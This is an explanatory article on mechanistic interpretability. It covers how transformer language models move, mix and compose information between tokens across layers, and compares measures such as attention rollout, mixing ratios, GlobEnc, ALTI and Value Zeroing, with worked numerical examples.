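# How transformers combine information from separate tokens across layers, and where that information is lost

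## Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Each token in the text has its own vector (a long list of numbers), which the network's layers update one after another.

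The next word of a text usually depends on several earlier tokens, so a transformer has to combine information from their separate vectors into one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to find out where this happens and what happens to the individual tokens afterwards. Much of their vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describe the transformer with essentially the same equations. All three mainly cover decoder-only models, the GPT-style design that produces text from left to right.

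### From text to vectors

A good model should continue the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The first step, tokenization, splits the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. If every other word is one token, the prompt has ten tokens, and "Colosseum" takes up positions 2 to 5. The splits can look arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

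The model then looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Some models add information about word order here, and others add it inside the attention computation. At this stage the vector at position 5 reflects the last fragment of "Colosseum" and nothing about the three before it.

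### What a layer does

Write h(i) for the vector at position i as it enters a layer. The layer changes it in two steps:

h′(i) = h(i) + Attn(h(1), h(2), …, h(i))

h″(i) = h′(i) + MLP(h′(i))

The result, h″(i), is the hidden state at position i after that layer, and it is what the next layer receives.

The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs. A single head computes a weighted sum:

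head(i) = a(i,1)·W h(1) + a(i,2)·W h(2) + … + a(i,i)·W h(i)

Each head has its own matrix W, which is the same for all positions. To get the attention scores a(i,j), the head computes a "query" vector from h(i) and a "key" vector from each h(j), takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The scores determine which positions the head draws on, and W determines what it takes from them. The head can't take everything in a hidden state, because it often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the hidden state has.

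A head's attention scores depend on the vectors it reads. If the scores were fixed, the head's output would be a linear function of those vectors, and we could calculate exactly how much each position contributed. The scores' dependence on the vectors is one reason attribution, which means dividing a result among the tokens behind it, is harder than it looks from the formula.

The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original length. It does this separately at each position, using the same weights each time.

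After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at all ten positions, but only the prediction at "of" is used to continue the prompt. To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again.

### Two consequences

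Only attention carries information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLPs would not let it use earlier tokens, since each MLP works on one position at a time. In the Colosseum prompt, such a model would predict whatever usually follows "of". In a transformer with attention, the vector at "of" can contain information about the Colosseum only because attention heads moved it there.

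The attention heads in each layer take the previous layer's hidden states as input. If layer 3 finishes combining the tokens of "Colosseum" at position 5, other positions cannot use the combined representation until layer 4.

The other consequence is that layers add to the vector and never replace it. Writing out the two update equations for the whole stack gives:

final h(i) = embedding(i) + all attention outputs at i + all MLP outputs at i

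Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. In their account, a layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, which it can do only by adding the negative of that output. They saw hints of such removal in trained models: some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mainly to their own position and write roughly the negative of what they read. This evidence comes from the weights, so it shows that a deleting mechanism could exist but gives little indication of how often one operates.

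"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" estimates that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the MLPs below have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Because all of these neurons write into the same space, a token's original vector can still be a term in the residual stream's sum but be hard to pick out from the other terms.

Current models normalize the vector that each block receives. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, doesn't subtract the mean. The equations above omit this step; strictly, Attn and MLP act on normalized copies of the stream. The stream remains a plain sum until a final normalization before the unembedding. For any given input the divisor is a single number, so one can still split the sum into contributions.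 But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so how much each contribution counts depends on what else is in the stream.

Some recent models replace the plain sum. *mHC* (2025) generalizes the residual connection to several parallel streams per position, with learned weights that mix the streams from layer to layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) present models with this design. Attention is still the only route between positions, because the streams mix only within a position. However, information persists less reliably than in a plain sum. Each row and column of the mixing matrix adds up to one, which preserves the total over the streams, but differences between them can average out without any layer writing an opposing vector. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind, by their account the first open one. They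 point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly.

### Which positions can hold a whole word

The sum in a head's output stops at position i because the causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the next position.

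When a word is split into several tokens, the causal mask prevents information about later fragments from reaching earlier positions at any layer. "Colosseum" occupies positions 2 to 5, so position 5 is the first where information from all four fragments can be combined. The same applies to names of several words. In "The Eiffel Tower", the hidden states at "Eiffel" would be identical if a different word followed. Experiments on names therefore tend to focus on the last token.

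However, the mask only determines the earliest position where a word's fragments can be combined. A model could also leave the fragments separate and have heads at "of" collect them one by one. Only measurements can show whether models do rebuild a word at its last fragment, a process called detokenization.

Encoder models such as Google's BERT have no causal mask. They are trained to fill in hidden words in the middle of a text, so every position reads from both sides, and the first fragment of a word can hold information about the whole word as easily as the last. The early BERT models also normalize the stream itself after each block, whereas current decoders normalize a copy of it. These differences matter because much of the older research, especially probing studies, used BERT and its relatives. Ferrando and colleagues think most of what they survey remains relevant across these designs.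 That seems reasonable for the rough order in which layers do things, but findings about which position holds what need to be checked again in decoders.

### How papers number layers

Some papers number the first layer 0, and others number it 1. Ferrando et al. and Barez et al. count from 1 and use 0 for the embedding. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count from 0, so "L0H0" is a head in the first layer. From here on, layer 1 is the first layer, layer 0 is the embedding, and "the hidden state at layer 5" is the vector after layer 5 has added its output. A layer number from a paper that counts from 0 is one lower than the number used here. The difference matters for claims about the first two or three layers, but hardly matters for a claim about the middle of a 32-layer model.

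### Three basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. For example, they could collect the hidden states at the last token of a landmark's name for thousands of prompts, label each with the landmark's country, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form this classifier can extract, but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned part of the task by itself, so researchers often train the same probe on random labels to see how much worse it does. Probing for earlier tokens has a further problem, because a probe that recovers "San" from the hidden state at "Francisco" may have learned only that the two words go together.

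*Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the debate over how powerful a probe should be. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input. Simple probes are therefore better suited to finding where a model combines tokens, because a powerful probe could do the combining itself. But if a linear probe doesn't find a property, that is only weak evidence that the property is absent, since it may be encoded nonlinearly.

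The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer and reads off the top tokens, leaving out everything that later layers would add to the running sum. On GPT-2 this gives sensible guesses that approach the final answer layer by layer, but on other models it can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. Even where the lens works, it is biased towards certain words, because intermediate layers may represent the same information differently from the last one. The paper's tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. With either lens,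 the top token at layer 10 may rank lower at later layers, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a vocabulary item.

Activation patching tests the causal effect of a model's internal vectors on its output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the vectors, then runs it on a second prompt with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the first run, and checks how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues took the hidden state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, at layer 20 in their display, and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that same hidden state, so the lens alone would have been a poor guide to the vector's effect.

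Patching vectors from a working run into a corrupted one shows which of them are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two together. If the corrupted prompt has random words in place of both tokens, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. In a working run, corrupting any part of the circuit breaks the prediction.

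A successful patch at layer 20 means the information had arrived by that layer, but it might have been there since layer 5, because a hidden state includes everything that earlier layers wrote. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so when both are about landmarks, it misses the parts of the model that handle landmarks in general. A negative result can also mislead, because other heads sometimes take over when one is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports, from models of up to 6 billion parameters, that how the prompt is corrupted and how the output is measured can change which parts of a model look important.

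## What counts as merging: moving, mixing and composing

"Merging" tokens can mean at least three things. Moving is copying a token's information to another position. Mixing is adding that information to the vector already there. Composing is computing something from several tokens that isn't a sum of separate contributions from each. In the phrase "hot dog", an attention head may move information about "hot" to the position of "dog". The head adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector there now contains information about both words. The model has composed them only if that vector represents the food, since neither word contributes that meaning by itself.

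Researchers usually say "context mixing" or "contextualization" when information from other tokens enters a vector, and "detokenization" for split words. "Pattern merging" isn't an established term. Context mixing and contextualization don't imply that the model has composed anything, and a plot of "dog" attending strongly to "hot" doesn't show that it has.

### A test for composing

Let f(a, b) be any number that a model computes from two tokens, such as a logit or one entry of a hidden state. Replace each token in turn, then both, and calculate

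f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

If f is a sum of separate contributions, g(a) + h(b), each contribution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero however complicated g and h are. A nonzero result means that the effect of changing one token depends on the other.

With a = b = 1 and a′ = b′ = 0, the test gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for a + b. For ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This function detects that both inputs are present, which is about the simplest case of composing. For a function that outputs 1 if at least one input is present, the test gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the two tokens duplicate each other.

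A single result of zero is weak evidence that a model only adds. With inputs of 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, because the ReLU has no effect above its threshold. One would have to try many replacements before concluding that the model only adds.

A nonzero result can also mislead, depending on where one reads f. The softmax is nonlinear, so the probabilities aren't sums even when the logits are, and normalization divides by a number that depends on both tokens. Either can produce an interaction in a model that has only added two vectors. Comparing the size of the interaction with that of ordinary word pairs is therefore more informative than testing whether it is exactly zero.

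Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues made this kind of comparison on GPT-2 and BERT in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024). They replaced tokens with padding, applied the test to the whole vector of output probabilities, and divided the length of the result by the length of the original vector. In both models, tokens interacted more when they were close to each other and to the word the model was predicting. Taking the length discards the sign, so a high score could mean either that tokens need each other or that they duplicate each other.

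### Attention, the MLP and the objection from selection

If the attention scores are fixed, each term in a head's weighted sum depends on the vector at only one position, so the test gives zero for any two of these vectors. Adding more heads or the residual connection doesn't change this, because they only add more terms of this kind.

The MLP works on one position at a time, but after attention that position holds information from several tokens. Suppose a neuron's input weights produce a + b, where a is 1 if the vector contains "hot" from the previous position, b is 1 if it contains "dog", and each is 0 otherwise. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Its output weights can then add a direction that represents the food, which neither word's vector contained. Real MLPs mostly use smoother functions than ReLU. In many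 current models they also multiply two transformed copies of the vector entry by entry, and a product of two inputs also passes the test (1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1).

Attention can compose information as well as move and mix it, so composition isn't limited to the MLP. Attention scores aren't fixed. Each score combines a query from one token with a key from another, so the amount of information a head moves depends on the pair, and attention can compose by selecting what to move.

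*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) reports measurements from Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. One head in the third layer responds to several idioms. The dot product between the query at "bucket" and the key at "kicked" is 72 in "He kicked the bucket", and the corresponding value in "He hit the sack" is 81. Crossing the idioms gives 50 for "bucket" with "hit" and 14 for "sack" with "kicked", so the interaction test gives 72 − 50 − 14 + 81 = 89. The softmax then magnifies such differences exponentially. The selection isn't always precise, though, because replacing "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail" only lowered the value from 72 to 66 on average.

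A theoretical argument also supports the objection. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a single masked attention layer can give each token a code specific to its context, which a feed-forward layer can then map to labels. The proof constructs suitable weights for sequences without repeated tokens, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

I think the objection succeeds, but composing by selection is limited in a way that composing by MLP isn't.

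Selection changes only the weights in the head's sum. It can signal a pair through how much of "kicked" arrives at "bucket", but unlike an MLP, it can't write a direction outside the span of the vectors in that sum.

How much selection matters seems to depend on the task. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied words split artificially into two tokens in Llama 2-7B. They found that patching queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, while patching the values that the heads moved had a large effect.

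### Word order, idioms and copied names

Plain averaging gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, (dog + bites + man)/3. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that attention doesn't inherently account for word order, so a model also needs position information. Adding a position vector to each word vector still leaves the two plain averages equal, because both sentences contain the same three words and the same three position vectors.

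Position has to affect how much each word contributes, or the form of its contribution. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes, so the attention scores can differ with word order. Suppose the scores were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first, second and third words, whatever the words were. The two sentences would then have different vectors, and a later component could extract who bit whom, but the interaction test would still give zero.

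Sensitivity to word order therefore doesn't prove that a model is composing. Linear composition treats the context as a bag of words only if each word contributes the same thing in every position, although Singhvi and colleagues equate the two. The model does need to compose to represent that a man biting a dog is unusual, because this is a fact about the combination.

"Hot dog" is a clearer case, and the evidence from similar phrases mostly fits. For a sentence ending in "completely blown away", *Faith-Shap* (2022) reports a score of 0.293 for the pair "blown, away" under its own interaction index, about twice the score of "blown" alone (0.146). In BERT, Singhvi and colleagues found stronger interactions inside multiword expressions than between average pairs, but in GPT-2 this held mainly at longer distances.

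BERT's interactions between fragments of the same word, however, were weaker than average. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the model can predict these fragments from their context, so removing them changes little. A weak interaction at the output therefore doesn't rule out that the model composed the fragments internally.

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave Llama3.2-1B unfinished sentences built from 245 idioms, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". They measured the total probability of continuations that fit the figurative reading ("old", "sick") and the literal one ("angry", "mad"). Then they replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the second layer's attention output lowered the figurative probability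 by 0.30 and raised the literal one by 0.16. Replacing the outputs of the first three MLPs had a similar effect. From the fifth layer on, replacing either kind of output had little effect.

Oh and colleagues conclude that early attention binds the tokens together and early MLPs turn the result into the figurative meaning. But the similar effects of the two interventions show only that the model needs both blocks. The order of events in Gemma 2-2B is better evidence for their reading. Gomes found that attention between the tokens of "a piece of cake" mattered in the first three layers. Starting in the fourth layer, the phrase moved closer to "That was easy" than altered versions such as "a slice of cake" did. By the fifth layer, its cosine similarity to that sentence was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.45 for the altered versions. But Gomes traced only attention between tokens, so the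 MLPs' role is an inference.

It helps to separate what a head moves from how the model selects it. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and a head can achieve this by copying information about "Mary" to the last position. The copied content comes from one token, but the choice of "Mary" over "John" depends on the others, because "John" occurs twice. If the second "John" became "Mary", the right answer would be "John". The test applied to the logit for "Mary" would therefore show an interaction between the first "Mary" and the second "John", even though the vector that arrives is only a transformed copy.

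### The MLP in attention maps

An attention map is a grid that shows how strongly each token contributes to each position. Early maps plotted attention scores. Later ones used the lengths of the vectors that the heads moved and included the residual connection and normalization, but left out the MLP. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) added the MLP to these maps.

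The difficulty is the activation function, g, because applying it to a sum of contributions isn't the same as applying it to each and adding the results. Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that moves a function's inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and credits each input with its share of the change in output. With a baseline of zero, the credits add up exactly to the output. Each neuron receives only a sum, so if the total input is s, a token that supplied x of it gets a credit of x·g(s)/s. The bias counts as one more input.

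Within a neuron, all tokens keep their relative shares. An MLP can still change how much each token counts at a position, without using input from other positions, because some neurons pass on their input and others don't. Suppose token A supplies −3 to one ReLU neuron and 1 to another, while token B supplies 1 and 2. Before the activation, A's contribution is the longer vector (length 3.2 against 2.2). The first neuron's total is −2, so it outputs zero. The second passes on its total of 3, so B's contribution is now twice as long as A's.

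Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to eleven BERT and RoBERTa models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million, using Wikipedia excerpts and film reviews. To see what the MLP amplified, they subtracted the map before the MLP from the map after it. They then sorted the 50 most amplified token pairs in each layer into categories. Many pairs were fragments of one word, such as "stud" and "ies" or "begin" and "ning". Others were words from the same phrase or name, such as "soap opera", "rather than" and "Colin Fleming". In some later layers, repetitions of the same word ranked high.

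Amplification correlated only weakly with how often the two tokens occur together in Wikipedia, with rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.14 in BERT-base. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen et al., 2025) finds that feed-forward layers tend to learn simple associations such as common word pairs. Both results can hold, because an MLP could learn which token tends to follow another without amplifying every frequent pair in its input.

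The components around the MLP undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the MLP through the residual connection was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so their sum mostly kept the earlier balance between tokens. Normalization weakened the effect further, because its learned weights tended to shrink the few dimensions where the MLP's output had very large values. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 per cent of dimensions with the smallest weights, the average change they measured from the MLP fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2, on a scale where zero means the ranking of contributions stayed the same. Since the maps measure vector length, a few large entries can dominate them, and it's unclear how much amplification would appear under another measure.

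The study is also limited because one author labelled the pairs and the models are tiny by current standards. More fundamentally, a larger share for "stud" at the position of "ies" is a change in mixing, which can happen without composition. When a = b = 1, the method gives a and b the same credits in ReLU(a + b − 1), which detects the pair, as in a + b − 1, which only adds them. The results are consistent with MLPs composing words and phrases, but establishing this requires an interaction test or an intervention.

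No one seems to have repeated the study directly on larger models. The closest follow-up in substance is by Busigin and Pinter, whose patching experiments on split words in twelve models support the view that attention transmits information and the MLP composes it. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) compares the strength of attention and feed-forward layers in trained models and concludes that feed-forward layers dominate in some regions of the vector space, though it calls this evidence preliminary.

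The closest successor in method is *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026), which applied integrated gradients to attention as well as the MLP in BERT-base. The attention scores change along with the inputs, so a token also gets credit for its effect on those scores. Suzuki and colleagues checked whether multiplying the credits for attention and the MLP gave the same result as computing credits for the whole layer. The agreement depended mainly on the baseline for attention, and it was best when every input started from the vector of the token whose output they were explaining. This baseline makes that token's own contribution zero, so they had to estimate it separately. When tokens interact, any method needs some convention for dividing the credit. For example, the formula ReLU(a + b − 1) doesn't determine how much of the output belongs to a and how much to b.

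## Measuring how much of each token a hidden state contains

Several measures divide a hidden state among the tokens that contribute to it, and their results can differ widely. For one vector in the example below, the share that comes from other tokens is 80, 40 or 14 per cent, depending on the measure. Researchers developed nearly all of these measures on encoders such as BERT, usually to correct a fault in an earlier measure.

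### Attention scores and rollout

The simplest approach treats attention scores as each token's share of the hidden state. If a head at position 3 gives position 1 a score of 0.5, token 1 counts as half of the hidden state at position 3. With several heads, the approach averages their scores. It ignores the residual connection, the MLP and the content of the vectors that the heads move. It also assumes that position 1 still holds only token 1, which is true in the first layer but becomes less accurate with depth.

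In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should be singular because of "key". They then replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token, a procedure called blank-out, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the first layer, attention scores ranked the tokens in a similar order to these drops, with a rank correlation of 0.69. In the other five layers, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

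Their alternative, attention rollout, traces the scores back to the input. Let A be the table of a layer's attention scores, averaged over heads, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. Rollout replaces this table with

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correction assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old vector at the same position, through the residual connection. Multiplying the adjusted tables of all L layers gives each token's share of each final hidden state:

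R = Â(L) × … × Â(2) × Â(1)

The product covers every path from a token to a position. Multiplying the shares along a path gives that path's credit, and adding the credit from all of the token's paths to that position gives its total.

Take three tokens, two layers and these attention scores:

| Position | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, Â | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, Â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
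| 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

In layer 2, position 3 takes 0.1 of its vector from position 1, 0.3 from position 2 and 0.6 from itself. Each of these positions is already a mixture after layer 1, so the final shares at position 3 are

0.1·(1, 0, 0) + 0.3·(0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.6·(0.25, 0.15, 0.6) = (0.34, 0.30, 0.36)

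Position 3 attends most strongly to position 2 in layer 2, yet token 2 ends up with the smallest share because part of the credit for position 2 goes to token 1, and the residual connection increases token 3's share. Multiplying the raw scores instead would give (0.66, 0.30, 0.04), so the half-residual correction raises token 3's share from 4 to 36 per cent. Abnar and Zuidema assumed the value of one half without measuring it.

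In the verb task, rollout's correlation with blank-out reached 0.71 at the last layer. Rollout improved on raw attention much less in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. That test used 100 sentences from film reviews and compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

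Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the entries of Â as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between a position and each token. In the example, this gives 0.65, 0.45 and 0.60 for position 3. The numbers don't add up to one because the algorithm computes each flow separately. Token 1 has the highest score here, whereas token 3 has the highest under rollout. Flow agreed with blank-out somewhat better than rollout did in the middle layers, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

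Abnar and Zuidema's encoder had no causal mask. They warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder, and recommended correcting for the number of positions that each position can read. The example has a causal pattern, so it shows this bias. Position 1 can read only itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If ten more layers repeated the scores of layer 2, token 1 would make up 94 per cent of position 3 and token 3 only 0.2 per cent. Trained decoders add to the bias because many heads give most of their attention to the first token while taking little content from it (an attention sink).

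*AtMan* (2023) introduces a competing method and compares it with rollout on generative decoders. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. With images as input, rollout assigned most of the credit to the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask. The comparison used a version of rollout modified to aggregate attention only from the answer positions, which may explain part of the poor result.

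Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number, and treats the result as a description of how attention propagates rather than how the hidden states change. This interpretation avoids most of the objections, but it doesn't support the claim that rollout measures what a hidden state contains.

### Vector lengths and the mixing ratio

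A high attention score on a short vector adds little to a hidden state. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore measured the vectors themselves. For given attention scores, the attention block's output at position i, including the residual connection, is a sum with one vector for each position it reads:

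c(i,j) = Σ a(i,j)·W h(j) for every other position j

c(i,i) = Σ a(i,i)·W h(i) + h(i)

The sums run over the heads. BERT then normalizes the result. Since the divisor s is a single number for any given input, one can normalize each contribution by itself:

g(c) = γ·(c − mean of c)/s

Here γ is the learned scale for each entry. The contribution of position j is the length of g(c(i,j)). The normalized parts add up exactly to the block's output, apart from constant bias terms.

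From these parts the paper computes a mixing ratio, which compares the total contribution of the other positions with what position i keeps of its own vector:

r(i) = ‖sum of g(c(i,j)) over the other positions‖ / (‖sum of g(c(i,j)) over the other positions‖ + ‖g(c(i,i))‖)

The double bars stand for length. In the example, the attention scores for position 3 in layer 1 were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Attention alone gives the other tokens 80 per cent, and the half-residual correction reduces this to 40 per cent. Suppose the vectors the head reads from positions 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 0.1, 1 and 1, and the residual vector at position 3 has length 2. If the contributions from positions 1 and 2 point in the same direction, their sum has length 0.5·0.1 + 0.3·1 = 0.35. If position 3's own contribution points in the same direction as its residual vector, their sum has length 0.2·1 + 2 = 2.2. The mixing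 ratio, without normalization, is then 0.35/(0.35 + 2.2), or about 14 per cent. If the contributions from positions 1 and 2 pointed in opposite directions, the ratio would be about 10 per cent.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar drop in real models. Their averages come from 992 Wikipedia excerpts:

| What the measure includes | Position 3 in the example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
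| Attention scores | 80% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention with vector lengths | 64% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention scores and a residual fixed at half | 40% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 14% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, actual residual and normalization | – | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The largest correction comes from the residual connection, whose vectors are much longer than those attention adds to them. Individual values varied widely around the averages, from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent in BERT-base. Smaller models mixed more per layer (37 per cent in BERT-tiny, against 15 per cent in BERT-large). In the middle and later layers, BERT mixed relatively more context into the mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word, which makes sense because that position has no word of its own to preserve.

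Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that attention affects hidden states less than researchers had assumed. This is true of a single layer, but it doesn't mean that hidden states contain little context, because the vector that the residual connection preserves at layer 8 has already been mixed by seven earlier layers. If every layer kept 81.2 per cent of a position's vector, as the BERT-base average suggests, only about 8 per cent of the original would come through all twelve layers without passing through another position. This figure is only a rough guide, because shares of length don't strictly multiply in this way and a token's information can also return through other positions.

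Length is also an imperfect indicator of importance, because a short vector can determine a prediction if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The measure also leaves out the MLP, which the same group addressed in the 2024 study of attention maps described above.

### From one layer to the whole network

The mixing ratio describes one layer. To follow tokens back to the input, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, combined the length-based measure with rollout. GlobEnc applies both of a BERT layer's normalizations, the one after attention and the one after the MLP, to each contribution:

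e(i,j) = ‖g₂(g₁(c(i,j)))‖

It then multiplies the resulting tables across layers, without the half-residual correction because the tables already include the actual residual. It leaves out the MLP's output, because the MLP's nonlinearity prevents a simple split into per-token parts. The MLP still slightly affects the result through the divisor in g₂, which depends on the complete vector.

To see which components mattered, Modarressi and colleagues compared several versions of the measure with gradient × input, a score that multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by the output's sensitivity to that entry. They used BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment in film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Abnar and Zuidema's rollout had an average rank correlation of −0.24 with the gradient scores. Replacing attention scores with vector lengths and using the actual residual raised the correlation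 to 0.73. Adding the first normalization lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. The pattern was the same on two other datasets.

A more complete description of each layer can give a worse result for the whole network. The exact decomposition of the attention block did worse, when multiplied across layers, than a version that ignored normalization entirely. The second normalization probably undoes much of the first one's rescaling, so including only one of them would distort every layer in the product.

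Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, raised two objections to measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector. First, a long vector may point away from the sum of the contributions. Second, a few entries in BERT's hidden states have very large values, and these dominate the length because its formula squares every entry.

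Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution is to the sum. Let y(i) be the attention block's output after normalization and t(i,j) the normalized contribution of position j. ALTI computes the distance between them by adding up the absolute differences of their entries, written ‖·‖₁:

d(i,j) = ‖y(i) − t(i,j)‖₁

ALTI(i,j) = max(0, ‖y(i)‖₁ − d(i,j)) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y(i)‖₁ − d(i,k))

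Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (1, 2), which add up to (2, 2). Their lengths are 3, 2 and about 2.2, so their length-based shares are 41, 28 and 31 per cent. ALTI instead uses absolute values, which add up to 4 for the entries of the sum. Measured the same way, the contributions are at distances of 3, 6 and 1 from the sum. Subtracting each distance from 4, and replacing negative results with zero, gives scores of 1, 0 and 3, or shares of 25, 0 and 75 per cent. The third token gets the largest share because it supplies all of the sum's second entry and its first entry has the same sign as the sum's.

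The second token scores zero because ALTI discards contributions that are too far from the result. Yet the token has a considerable effect, since the sum would be (4, 2) without it. The weakness of this rule is that a token that removes information can get the same score as one that does nothing. ALTI also leaves out the MLP and, like GlobEnc, multiplies its tables across layers. An extension, ALTI-Logit, attributes the output scores of decoders.

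### Taking out one token's value

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoided splitting the MLP by recomputing the layer. In a head's sum, the vector that a position supplies is its "value". Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value of position j to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer and compares the new hidden state at position i with the original:

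VZ(i,j) = 1 − cos(h″(i), h″(i) with the value of j set to zero)

The score is zero if removing the value leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged. The comparison takes place after the MLP and both normalizations, so the score includes their effects without any rule for dividing credit.

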